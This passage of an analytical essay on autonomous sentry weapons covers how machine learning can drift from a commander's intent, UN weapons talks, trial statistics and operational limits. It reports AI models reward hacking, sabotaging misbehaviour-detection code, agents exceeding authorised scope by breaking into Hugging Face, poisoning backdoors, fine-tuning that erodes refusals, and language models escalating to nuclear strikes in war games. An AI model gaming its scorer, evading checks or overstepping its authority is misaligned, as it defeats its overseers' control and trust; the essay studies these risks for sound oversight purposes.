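That describes w = 0 rather well. But Rule B at least makes the weight visible, so an opponent can ask who chose it and demand a different one. The objection is stronger against a learned model, whose weights nobody chose openly, and against an army that keeps its settings secret.

Schwarz also denies that people weigh decisions by optimising. She draws on Thomas Beschorner and Florian Krause to say that people imagine possible futures, can make unexpected decisions, and know that others will judge them. This account is plausible, and it explains why a human sentry might spare the man carrying a casualty even though his orders never mentioned casualties. But it does not show that people's decisions turn out better overall. The soldiers who fired on cars at checkpoints in Iraq could also imagine possible futures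 and expected others to judge them, yet most of the people they killed were civilians.

Her last objection is that people can obscure who is responsible for a decision by inserting a technical system into it, for which she borrows the term "agency laundering." An officer could say that the software chose the gun, and the programmer could say that the officer approved the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) restates the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines, but that principle alone is not enough to identify who set w to zero. An army can make responsibility harder to evade by recording each threshold and weight, the reason for it, and the name of the officer who approved it.

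Supporters of encoding can reply that human orders are incomplete too. "Let nobody reach the post" includes no weights, probabilities or list of exceptions. Arkin lists unclear orders, whose intent soldiers may misread, as one possible explanation for war crimes. He does not think a robot needs a person's full moral faculties, because he would confine it to narrow situations where a limited set of rules is enough.

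The reply is a good answer to critics who demand a complete rule for a machine, because nobody gives a soldier one either. But a sentry can fill the gaps in his orders while looking at the person approaching, by asking his lieutenant what he meant or guessing from what he knows of the lieutenant. In a fixed program, somebody has already filled each gap, deliberately or by default, before anyone approaches. If one soldier guesses wrongly, another may guess better the next night, but every robot with the same settings will make the same mistake until somebody changes them.

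Engineers could try to close the gaps by letting the robot learn from what happens at the post. Schwarz quotes Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1954 that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal minded", while one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its makers would have.

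## How learning can move the weapon away from the commander's intent

### Learning in the field and retraining between missions

A sentry robot that learns in the field changes its own software while on guard. After firing at one man, it may respond differently to the next. The lieutenant who switched it on at dusk has never seen the version of the software then in use. If the robot is instead retrained between missions, it only records what happens during each mission. Engineers later use the recordings to train a new version, and someone decides whether to install it.

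Retraining therefore gives people time to examine a change before it affects anyone, but they may not use that time. An army that installs a new version every month without examining it closely can get drift, a gradual change that nobody decided on, just as easily as an army whose robots learn in the field.

The ICRC worries most about weapons whose functioning changes through machine learning after activation. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what such a weapon will do, they lack control over its effects, and the ICRC thinks this could make the weapon indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere. It wants a treaty to ban weapons that are unpredictable in this way. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contained a related ban on using a weapon when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Neither proposal treats every learning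 weapon as unlawful, and hardly anyone would object to a robot that learns, in a sense, by adjusting its microphone to the wind.

Little is publicly known about learning in fielded weapons, and most of what is known concerns data that could be used for retraining. In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of battlefield footage since 2022. Its founder described the footage as food for AI. Such an archive makes retraining possible, but it does not show which weapons have changed or how, and armies have reasons to keep that secret. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey told the UN experts in September 2026 that nothing in their report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

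The evidence for the mechanisms below comes from games, simulations, language models and police records. None of it shows learning moving an autonomous weapon away from its commander's intent in the field.

### A reward that leaves out harm

Engineers often train software by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The lieutenant wants his soldiers alive and the lost shepherd unharmed. Suppose the engineers' scoring rule covers only part of what he wants and gives one point for every person who fails to reach the post.

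In the previous section's invented example, two of the 1,000 people who approach are attackers. A warning turns back 30 per cent of attackers and 90 per cent of harmless people, which leaves about 101 people still walking, nearly all of them harmless. If each weapon stops harmless people as reliably as attackers, a robot that stuns all 101 scores about 970 points and kills one harmless person, while a robot that shoots them scores about 995 points and kills 80. Training would favour the gun because it scores 25 points more and the scoring does not penalise the 79 extra deaths.

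A penalty of a third of a point for each harmless person killed would reverse the choice. But somebody would have to find out which of the dead were harmless, and the robot cannot do that from 60 metres away.

The same reward has a less obvious flaw. If it only counts people who come within 100 metres, the robot gets no reward when a man sees its lamp and turns back at 150 metres. Training could then produce a robot that leaves its lamp off until people are close. It would frighten away fewer people but stop more, which would raise its monthly score.

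Researchers call it reward hacking when software gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published figures for OpenAI's model o3. On one set of research engineering tasks, METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts, about 30 per cent. On a larger and more varied set, it found only 8 cases in 1,087. METR thinks one reason for the gap is that the model could see the code that scored it in the first set. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned that. METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. A sentry's software might likewise describe the lieutenant's intent correctly when questioned and still act to maximise its score when on guard.

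A model that learns to hack its reward can also start to misbehave outside the task. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that allowed the cheats. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In 12 per cent of runs it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because training no longer linked cheating with disobedience. This result matters for a sentry that runs on a large language model. A small network that only recognises people on a thermal camera has no general habits to corrupt, but it can still learn to shoot because doing so earns 25 points.

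In July 2026, OpenAI software agents, which were not weapons, exceeded their authorised scope outside the laboratory. They broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR reported that August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### A goal that fits only the training conditions

A correct reward does not guarantee that the software learns the intended goal. Suppose the engineers do penalise harm, and train the sentry on recordings in which 98 per cent of attackers crossed the open field and 98 per cent of harmless people kept to the road. A network that classifies people only by where they walk will be right 98 per cent of the time, and will also pass a test that uses recordings from the same place. If a shell then blocks the road and everyone crosses the field, the network will mark them all as attackers.

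In goal misgeneralisation, software stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. In one of the standard demonstrations, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

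A second experiment from that year, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, is closer to the sentry's situation after a ceasefire. An agent on a grid earned points for apples and lost points when monsters attacked it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The researchers trained it in short games, where monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields made sense. In longer games the monsters eventually ran out, but the agent kept collecting shields and neglected the apples. The rules and the reward had not changed, so checking the reward would not have revealed the fault.

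These were small networks in toy worlds, and modern models have seen far more varied data. Size alone does not solve the problem, though, because if two goals fit all the examples, the examples cannot show which one the software has learned. The CoinRun result suggests a cheap precaution. Engineers can stage approaches that break the usual pattern, with attackers on the road and shepherds in the field, but they have to think of the pattern first. The road is easy to think of, but a network might instead have picked up the time of night, or the identical boots worn by the soldiers who played attackers.

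### Records that turn everyone shot into an attacker

Suppose that 10 per cent of the people who ignore a warning are attackers, that soldiers in the post shoot some of these people at random, and that the log then lists everyone they shot as an attacker. It lists all the others correctly, since they either attack or do not. If f is the share of people shot, then:

Recorded rate of attackers = f + (1 − f) × 0.10

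| Share of people shot | Recorded rate of attackers | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One tenth | 19% | 10% |
| Three tenths | 37% | 10% |
| Half | 55% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If engineers retrain the sentry on this log, its software will adopt the recorded share of attackers, 55 per cent, as its estimate. That exceeds the 51 per cent threshold for using the gun under Rule B, the rule that minimises expected deaths, when attackers' lives are given no weight. The robot then fires on everyone in the group. The next log records no one as harmless, so the estimate rises to 100 per cent and later data will never lower it. Of every 1,000 people who ignored a warning, 900 would be harmless, and on the earlier figures the gun would kill 720 of them.

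Assuming that soldiers shoot at random somewhat overstates the error, because they probably choose attackers more often than chance would. If 40 per cent of the people they shot were attackers, shooting a tenth of the group would give a recorded rate of 16 per cent instead of 19.

Rule B also changes the robot's behaviour abruptly. At 19 or 37 per cent the robot still only stuns, so false records of shootings have no visible effect until the estimate reaches 51. People's own behaviour can raise it that far. Suppose that each month the soldiers shoot the share of people that the robot's screen showed the month before. Starting from the true 10 per cent, the recorded rate climbs to 19, 27, 34, 41 and 47 per cent, and in the sixth month it reaches 52. No month's rise is larger than nine points, so an officer who compared each version only with the last one might approve all six.

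The loop can run much faster, even without any shooting. At 10 per cent, Rule B stuns everyone who ignores the warning. If the log lists each of them as an attacker the robot stopped, the recorded rate is 100 per cent after one round, and the next version uses the gun.

Governments have kept similar records. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a drone strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence gathered after their deaths proved them innocent. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said that the people who trained it had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify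 militants and described its software as a tool for analysts. Both cases show that the kind of label the loop needs is plausible, though people made the decisions to strike, so neither is an example of an autonomous weapon drifting.

A similar loop can occur in software that assigns police patrols. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that if officers mostly record crime where the software sends them, and the software learns from those records, it can end up sending nearly all officers to one district whatever the true crime rates are. They proposed giving less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled districts.

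For the sentry, the better remedy is to check each case afterwards. Soldiers go out, see whether the man carried a grenade or a torch, and log what they found. The log then correctly separates attackers from harmless people, so the rate stays at 10 per cent however many people the soldiers shoot. Soldiers can also check the people the robot stunned, who can explain themselves.

Partial checking helps less than expected if unchecked cases still get the old label by default. Suppose the soldiers shoot half the group and check 80 per cent of those they shot, while the log lists the rest of those shot as attackers. The recorded rate of attackers is still 19 per cent. If the log marks the unchecked cases as *unknown* and the engineers leave them out of training, the rate returns to 10 per cent, provided the unchecked cases resemble the rest. They may not, because soldiers are least likely to walk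 out to a body when they are under fire, which is also when the person is most likely to have been an attacker.

Checking is also risky, because somebody has to leave the post, perhaps at night, to search a man who may be wearing an explosive vest. The evidence may also be ambiguous, since a dead man with a phone could have been calling his family or correcting mortar fire. To be accurate, the log needs a third label for ambiguous cases, and the commander has to accept that there will be many of them.

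### Enemies who provide the lessons

Opponents can shape the data a weapon learns from. Suppose that in one month 20 soldiers really surrender to the sentry and five raise their hands as a trick and then attack. In the log, a fifth of the people with raised hands are attackers. If the retrained version stuns or shoots some people who raise their hands, other soldiers hear about it. The next month only five soldiers dare to really surrender, while five more pretend, and the recorded share of attackers rises to half. One more false surrender would bring it to 55 per cent, above the threshold for using the gun.

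This calculation assumes accurate records. If the log also lists everyone shot with raised hands as a pretender, the change comes sooner.

An enemy commander whose men are deserting might want the robot to fire on people who surrender, because that would keep his men in their trenches. He could teach it to do so by sacrificing a few volunteers in fake surrenders, which would be perfidy. The army using the robot would still be responsible if the robot then shot a soldier who sincerely surrendered, because other people's fake surrenders do not remove his protection under Article 41. Fake surrenders may also make the army's own sentries suspicious, but a lieutenant can order them to keep accepting surrenders. Such an order would not change what the robot does unless somebody had given its software a rule that overrides its learned estimate.

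Opponents could also teach the software the opposite. They might pay villagers to walk up to the post every evening and turn back at the lamp until the software rated that kind of approach as harmless, and then send an attacker to approach the same way.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to produce racist messages. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training language models of several sizes on text that included documents they had tampered with. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion, although the largest trained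 on far more clean text. Adding ordinary data may therefore not weaken the effect of tampered documents.

Producing gibberish is a much simpler effect than firing on someone who surrenders, and the researchers could write their documents word for word. An enemy in front of a thermal camera has less control over the data the engineers eventually use. He also needs the army to retrain on what he shows it, which is a reason to have people review unusual cases before adding them to the training data.

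### What retraining can erase

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same large set of numbers, called weights. Training on new examples changes those weights, and nothing preserves the old behaviour unless the training also includes old examples. Researchers call this loss of old behaviour catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first skill as it learned the second.

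Suppose the sentry's first version recognised 95 of 100 staged surrenders. In November it starts mistaking padded coats for body armour, so engineers retrain it on 5,000 winter images, none of which shows anyone with his hands up. The new version handles coats well and its overall accuracy rises, but it recognises only 80 of 100 surrenders. Nobody notices because the engineers tested the fix for coats and did not repeat the surrender test.

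Training can weaken restraint in language models in the same way. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions and answers. The model then complied with 31.8 per cent of harmful requests, up from 5.5 per cent, though nobody had tried to weaken its refusals.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. When the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned from what the examples implied about the assistant, and not only from the code. A version of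 the study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports such answers in up to half of cases for some models.

In February 2026 Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft described a deliberate attack in which they trained models on a single request, for a fake news article that would cause panic, and rewarded answers that complied. This made 15 openly available models less likely to refuse harmful requests on unrelated subjects. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had complied with 13 per cent of harmful requests before the training and complied with 93 per cent after it.

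These results apply most directly to a sentry that is instructed in ordinary words, as in the robot constitutions of the previous section. If an army further trained the sentry's model on recordings of successful ambushes, it might weaken the sentry's restraint at the checkpoint, even if every ambush had been lawful. Only the result about forgetting applies to a simple recognition network.

Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into each new round of training. They have to store the old recordings and decide how many to include. The recordings may also cover too few conditions; for example, every surrender in the archive may show soldiers in summer uniform.

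### Approvals that become training data

Suppose the army has a soldier approve or reject each action the robot's software recommends. His answers look like ideal training data because they seem to show what a person on the spot would have done.

In a hypothetical case, the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The soldier reviewing them is tired, has a few seconds for each, and catches ten of the errors. He approves the other 990 recommendations. Engineers who treat every approval as a correct answer will conclude that the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Retraining on those approvals then reinforces the 90 errors he missed.

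If he trusts the system more the next month and catches only five, the log appears to show an improvement, so the commander may give him even less time for each decision. The rejection rate falls both when the software gets better and when the person checking it stops paying attention, and no one can tell from the log which has happened.

The officers who described Lavender to +972 said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that it was a man, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Such approvals give almost no evidence of whether the target was a militant. An engineer who used them as labels would be training the next version to repeat the last version's classifications, including its errors.

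A better source is a second officer who reviews a sample of the recordings later, without time pressure and without seeing what the software recommended. In 100 random cases he would find about ten errors, compared with one in the log. The review takes up an officer's working hours, and he may know the outcome, which the soldier could not. The army should hide that from him too if it wants to know what a careful person would have done with the information available at the time.

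### The United Nations clause on mission parameters

The December 2025 draft's clause on weapons that significantly modify their mission parameters without human intervention was one in a list of recommended measures and did not ban weapons that learn.

Early in 2026, some participants in the talks raised concerns about the word "significantly", according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A few added that AI systems are updated all the time and that the text should require new training and technical support after each change. By 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which Bonnie Docherty delivered to the experts, could summarise the clause as an assurance that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters".

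The wording then changed from "significant" to "material". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts, Britain proposed "material impact" as the test for when a state must review a modified weapon, because legal reviewers know that standard. The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the transcripts, he told delegates that the draft now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He described the other changes to the sub-paragraph that probably contained this clause as mainly stylistic.

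The experts adopted their report the next day, and the clause was apparently paragraph 36(d) by then. The drafts differ, so a reviewer who needs the exact wording should take it from the report itself, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said hours before the adoption that, in its view, paragraph 36(d) still lets a weapon act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, as long as it stays within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Turkey added that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

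On either reading, the clause covers less drift than one might expect. In the example of the false records, only the software's estimate of how many people were attackers changed. The sentry's area, its hours, the class of people it could engage and the 51 per cent threshold all stayed the same. Unless that estimate counts as a mission parameter, the robot went from stunning everyone to shooting everyone without a change in any parameter. The clause may also fail to cover retraining between missions, because an engineer who installs a new version every month has intervened, however little he understood of it. And a state that accepts Turkey's reading could argue that a robot which learns to fire earlier to save itself is still working within what its commander authorised.

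"Material" is a better word than "significantly" only if someone specifies the baseline for measuring the change. A change of nine points in a month may not look material, but the 42 points that the estimate gained over six months plainly are.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability mattered most for drift. Britain had told the experts that "traceable" usually means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic of its decisions, although it suggested replacing the word with "explainability". Without a record of where the data came from, nobody could discover that the sentry's log listed people as attackers only because someone had shot them. In the United Nations' *Seventh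 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the report and said that its measures against risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. States could read that requirement as covering each retrained version, but they do not have to. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points out that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block anything stricter.

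### What the remedies cost

An army can forbid learning in the field and freeze the software before each mission. This has little downside for a sentry robot, because it stands in one place and soldiers 60 metres behind it can switch it off. The downside is greater for a drone that meets a new kind of jamming every week. Frozen software also keeps its faults, and an enemy who discovers that the robot overlooks people crawling through wet grass can use the same trick every night until the next version arrives. Freezing also doesn't keep the robot in line with the commander's intent when the surroundings change, as after a ceasefire. If the next version is trained on bad records, freezing only delays the problem.

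Fixed limits outside the learned part of the system hold regardless of what the training did. The army can cap the number of rounds the gun fires in a night, restrict its arc with a metal stop, or fit a switch that disconnects it. An officer can also set the expected rate of attackers by hand and bar the software from learning it from the robot's own log, which would have prevented the loop. A rule such as "never fire at a person with raised hands" is weaker because it depends on a learned detector to recognise raised hands. If the winter retraining has damaged the detector, the software still contains the rule but fails to apply it to one surrender in five.

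Such limits are crude, since a robot with three rounds cannot stop six attackers. An officer who sets the rate by hand may set it wrongly or forget to update it when the front moves, and a robot that isn't allowed to learn will keep using the wrong rate.

The army can also require a person to approve every change. Because that person cannot judge a new version by reading its weights, he needs to see the old and new versions run on the same recorded approaches, with a list of every case in which the new version chose the less-lethal weapon instead of a warning, or the gun instead of the less-lethal weapon. The comparison should include the version the army first approved as well as last month's. In the example of the rising rate, the sixth month's comparison would then have shown a rise of 42 points instead of five.

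Approving an update takes time, during which soldiers may face a threat that the old version misses, and a material change may also call for a new weapons review. Officers who approve updates can become fatigued, just as soldiers can when giving approvals at the screen. An officer who has passed eleven harmless updates will probably check the twelfth less closely, particularly if refusing it means explaining to the soldiers at the post why their robot still cannot tell a padded coat from body armour.

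## Testing, limiting and supervising the weapon

The reviewer who cleared the first version of the robot and the officer who approves or refuses an update both need to know how often each version picks the wrong level of force. They can learn this only from trials. The commander then has to decide how much freedom to give a robot with that record.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state carries out this weapons review itself, no outside body checks the result, and the state does not have to publish it. Ukraine told the UN experts in September 2026, according to the automatic United Nations transcripts, that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some of its parties have none. The United States,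 which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own rules. Its Directive 3000.09 also requires autonomous weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to them.

A review that lists the circumstances in which the sentry robot may operate is more useful than a verdict of "lawful", because almost any weapon is lawful somewhere, such as on an empty hillside. On minimum force, the reviewer should ask how often the robot uses too much force, how often it uses too little, in which conditions, and how trained soldiers perform in the same staged approaches. The reviewer needs both error rates because a robot that only flashes its lamp would never wrongly kill anyone but would let every determined attacker through.

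Before the trials, lawyers and officers have to write down the right response to each approach. Their answers will differ between a checkpoint and a front line, and the lawyers and officers will sometimes disagree with each other. The reviewer should record those disagreements, since they show where the law or the orders are unclear. Ready-made cases exist. UNODA lists workshops in Geneva where UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, took delegates through scenarios of autonomous weapons in use, with legal questions for each.

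Invented results might look like this:

| Conditions | Too much force: robot | Too much force: soldiers | Too little force: robot | Too little force: soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3% | 4% |
| Fog | 4.0% | 1.5% | 12% | 9% |

If nine nights in ten are clear, the robot uses too much force in about 0.6 per cent of approaches overall and the soldiers in about 1 per cent. An army that looked only at those averages would use the robot in all weather, although in fog it is nearly three times as likely as a soldier to use too much force. The reviewer should also count wrongful killings separately, because the table lists both stunning and shooting a man who needed only a warning as "too much".

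The army has to ask for such trials early. UNODA's page describes a report on military procurement by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Procurement is the stage at which states specify how people and machines will work together and carry out legal reviews. If a reviewer first raises the problem of fog after the army has bought 200 robots, the army will probably add a warning label rather than fit a better sensor.

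### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot faces n harmless people in independent trials and never chooses the gun. The true rate of wrongful lethal choices, p, could still be above zero. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, so testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a robot makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is 1 per cent. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, the bound is 1 in 1,000. This means that a robot with a higher error rate would probably have made a mistake in the trials, not that this robot will shoot one harmless person in 1,000.

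A single mistake makes the requirement much heavier:

| Wrongful lethal choices in the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

Testers can invalidate the calculation by starting again after each failure. A robot that wrongly shoots 1 person in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing a 3,000-person test without a wrongful shooting. If the army keeps repeating the test without changing the robot, the robot has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The reviewer therefore needs the results of every attempt.

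The 3,000 trials also have to be repeated in each combination of conditions that matters. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and two kinds of clothing make 24 combinations, which require 72,000 trials. At 100 staged approaches a night, that takes 720 nights. If the testers spread 3,000 trials over all 24 combinations, each gets 125, and the upper bound for each is 2.4 per cent. A robot that shoots one harmless person in 42 on foggy winter nights would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing its 125 trials in those conditions without a mistake.

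Few armies will run 72,000 trials for a sentry robot. They can instead test fewer combinations properly and not allow the robot to use its gun in the others.

Comparing the robot with soldiers takes many trials too. Suppose that in 1,000 staged approaches each, soldiers wrongly choose lethal force 10 times and the robot does so 4 times. Even if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

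### Simulations and opponents who adapt

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 soldiers each walk up to the robot 100 times, the 3,000 trials cover only 30 bodies and 30 gaits. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r measures how alike one person's trials are. With m at 100 and r at 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 275 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

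A computer can simulate a million approaches to the robot overnight, but the simulation includes only what its programmers thought of. Suppose 1 in 200 real visitors carries something on his head, the simulation has no such people, and the robot takes them all for attackers. The robot will then misjudge at least 0.5 per cent of real visitors, however many simulated runs it passes. Simulations are good for finding faults and for testing events that would be dangerous to stage with real people, such as a grenade attack, but they are much weaker evidence that no faults remain.

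According to United Nations transcripts of the debate in Geneva, Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the experts' text to mention *realistic* simulations, and Ukraine said that these must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain replied that armies may not need simulations in every case if they can establish a weapon's performance in other ways. The ICRC had urged states in August to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Britain's argument is reasonable for systems with long service records, but no robot that decides whether to shoot people on foot has such a record.

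Enemies make the problem worse because they do not behave like a random sample. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, says engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines. The next day they asked eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. Almost nobody approaches a post in a cardboard box, so random trials would put the danger near zero, but an enemy who knows the trick will use it every time.

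An enemy can also exploit a robot that shoots people it should spare. If he finds that it shoots people carrying long umbrellas, he can send villagers out with umbrellas and film the result. A review should therefore include a period in which a team playing the enemy tries to make the robot both shoot the wrong people and hold fire on legitimate targets, and it should report how long each trick took to find. The 3/n formula does not apply to that part of the test.

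### When retraining calls for a new review

Three thousand trials without a failure are evidence only about the version of the weapon that was tested. Britain's "material impact" criterion would apply to changes in how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or in its expected effects. Turkey insisted that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, Acheson (2026) reported an earlier worry that the draft framed reviews and tests as recommendations.

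For minimum force, a change is material if the new version uses more force than the approved one in any condition the review covered. New ammunition, a new sensor, or a move from a front line to a checkpoint can have that effect, even if the software stays the same. Lowering the weight the software gives to an attacker's life is also a material change, even though a soldier might do it in a settings menu.

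An army could not rerun the whole test every month, so it has to rely mostly on replaying recorded approaches through the old and new versions of the software. The American directive requires a form of this, called regression testing, after software changes.

Testing a new version of the robot by replaying recorded approaches has two weaknesses. The man in a recording was responding to the old version, so if the new version warns him ten seconds earlier, testers cannot tell from the recording whether he would have stopped. Engineers who see the same recordings every month may also unintentionally tune the robot to them. Testers should withhold some recorded approaches from the engineers and stage new ones whenever a new version changes the robot's timing.

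### Language models in simulated wars

A sentry that took its instructions in ordinary words would run on a language model, and researchers have already put such models in charge of simulated conflicts. The best-known study, now dated, is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in January 2024. In it, each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played eight invented nations over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The nations they played built up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

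The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Many of the models' answers matched the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed more when the scenario changed.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested targeting more directly by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose what to strike in 90 simulated conflicts. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent, and tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. Llama averaged about 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9, so an army's choice of model affects how restrained its targeting is.

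In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Newer models have since replaced all three.

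None of these experiments tested minimum force. The models chose from written menus on behalf of governments or headquarters, with no camera picture to interpret and no man 60 metres away. A model may also respond to a war game as a game rather than a real decision, or imitate the many books in which crises end in war. A reviewer therefore cannot use the rate of simulated nuclear strikes, high or low, to judge how often a model would shoot a shepherd.

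The studies show that two models given the same instructions can use very different amounts of force, and that a small change in the situation, such as a deadline, can change one model's choices considerably. Testers of a language-model sentry would have to run each approach many times, varying the wording of the orders and the time limits. They would also need to have soldiers face the same cases. Lamparth's study included a human comparison, but the simulations by Rivera and Payne did not.

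### Turning intent into limits

The commander cannot change the robot's error rate before nightfall, but he can limit its opportunities to make errors. Suppose it wrongly shoots 1 harmless person in 1,000, the highest rate consistent with its 3,000 clean trials, and 20 harmless people approach each night. The chance of at least one wrongful shooting is about 2 per cent in one night, 13 per cent in a week and 45 per cent in a month. An officer who switches the robot on "until further notice" accepts the monthly risk, even if he has not calculated it.

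The experts' December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS *Rolling text*, suggested limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. For the lieutenant who wants his soldiers alive and lost shepherds unharmed, such limits might look like this:

| Limit | Setting for tonight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Only the open ground in front of the post; the road is outside it | Civilians use the road |
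| Duration | 22:00 to 05:00, then off unless an officer renews it | He has judged this night and no other |
| Target types | People who aim or fire a weapon at the post; no vehicles | The robot cannot tell who else is a fighter |
| Default force | Lamp and loudspeaker | Most people who come are harmless |
| Less-lethal weapon | The soldier on watch may allow it, for five minutes at a time | He can see the camera picture |
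| Gun | Only the lieutenant may allow it, or the soldier on watch if the post is under fire | A mistake is irreversible |
| Number of uses | Two less-lethal shots, then a person must check | The same fault could repeat all night |
| Fog, lost link or ceasefire | Back to lamp and loudspeaker | Nobody has tested it in fog, and the other two change who can decide or what is lawful |

Every row in the table has a drawback. An enemy can disarm the robot by jamming its link, because without the link it can only warn. On a front line with no civilians, a commander might reasonably let the robot fire without human approval, within a narrow arc and for a few hours. He should then write down why, because the next officer will inherit the setting and otherwise won't know the reason for it.

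Permission to use more force should expire automatically, because a soldier who raises the level during an attack may forget to lower it afterwards. The software should not be able to raise the level itself, even when its estimate of the danger goes up. Under these settings, a person must approve each use of the robot's gun, but the robot still decides on its own whom to warn.

The American directive similarly requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

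### Forty seconds or twelve

A supervisor can only make a difference if he has time to act. At a walk of 1.5 metres a second, a man covers the 60 metres from the robot to the post in 40 seconds. At a run of 5 metres a second, he covers them in 12. (The earlier examples used a slightly slower walk and a faster run.)

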